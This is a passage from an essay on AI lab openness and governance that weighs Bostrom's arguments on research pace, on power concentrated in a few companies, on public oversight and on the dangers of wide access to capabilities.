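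Bostrom thought that one developer voluntarily becoming more open would plausibly speed up progress, especially in theoretical work. He was unsure about a rule or social norm that pushed every developer to be open, because it might reduce how much they all invested. Developers would still have some incentive to invest, since copying takes time and a company can profit from related products. The argument is therefore stronger for voluntary publication than for a government mandate that all labs publish.

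People worried about a race may also welcome slower progress. But Bostrom expected modest changes in openness to affect the pace only slightly, and he cared more about how close the competitors were to each other.

If the argument is right, saying nothing about research does the most damage, because outsiders may not know there is anything to look for. The argument also counts against leaving out details, delaying publication in a fast-moving field and publishing only successes. Refusing to release weights mainly hurts people who would have adapted the model, and does less harm if the company explains its methods.

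### Knowledge and power in a few companies

The last argument concerns who controls AI, and would matter even if closure did nothing to slow research:

1. Knowing how to build the most capable AI gives a company economic and political power.
2. Closure keeps that knowledge within a few companies.
3. The public can't oversee the use of power that it can't examine.

Conclusion: closure concentrates power in companies that the public can't hold to account.

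This worry helped to inspire OpenAI. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably feared leaving the power to create AGI with a few, but that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be.

If the labs published all their methods, the main beneficiaries would be other rich companies and governments, because few others have the computing power to use them. Five frontier labs were probably using more than a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

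Bostrom expected something like this. If everyone had the same algorithms, influence would depend more on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth. Some people might prefer that to leaving the future to whichever lab happened to make a breakthrough. But he also saw that openness could help a small group, because if only one important idea were missing from what was public, a few people could supply it without repeating everyone else's work. Which effect would be larger depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarcer. For training today's largest models, computing power seems to be scarcer.

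Wide access also has dangers. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and far more expensive to defend against. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely one of them is to eventually release it, perhaps by accident. If AI gave people similarly dangerous abilities, publishing everything would reduce the power of a few companies but create a much worse problem.

The public needs less information to oversee a lab than a competitor needs to copy it. A legislature deciding whether to restrict a model has to know what the model can do, what the company plans to do with it and who inside the company can stop it, but not the settings of the training run. Shevlane and Dafoe, who were more cautious about publishing, also recognised that openness lets people see which projects a lab is pursuing and hold it responsible for the safety of those projects.

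On this view, a lab should not stay silent about a powerful model that it uses internally, publish only reassuring evidence about risk, or deny independent evaluators access. Delaying disclosure is objectionable if the public learns of a model only after the important decisions about it have been made. Leaving training details out of public documents is easier to defend if someone accountable to the public can see them.

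Telling only the government doesn't fully solve the problem. Officials can act on information that would be dangerous to publish, as the American government could when Anthropic and OpenAI told it about the cryptographic weaknesses. But Bostrom pointed out that openness about capabilities also makes it easier for a state to take over a leading AI project at the right moment, while openness about methods and code makes this harder by spreading the knowledge. A government that learns what the labs can do while its citizens don't may become more powerful than any of the companies, with even less public scrutiny of how it uses that knowledge.
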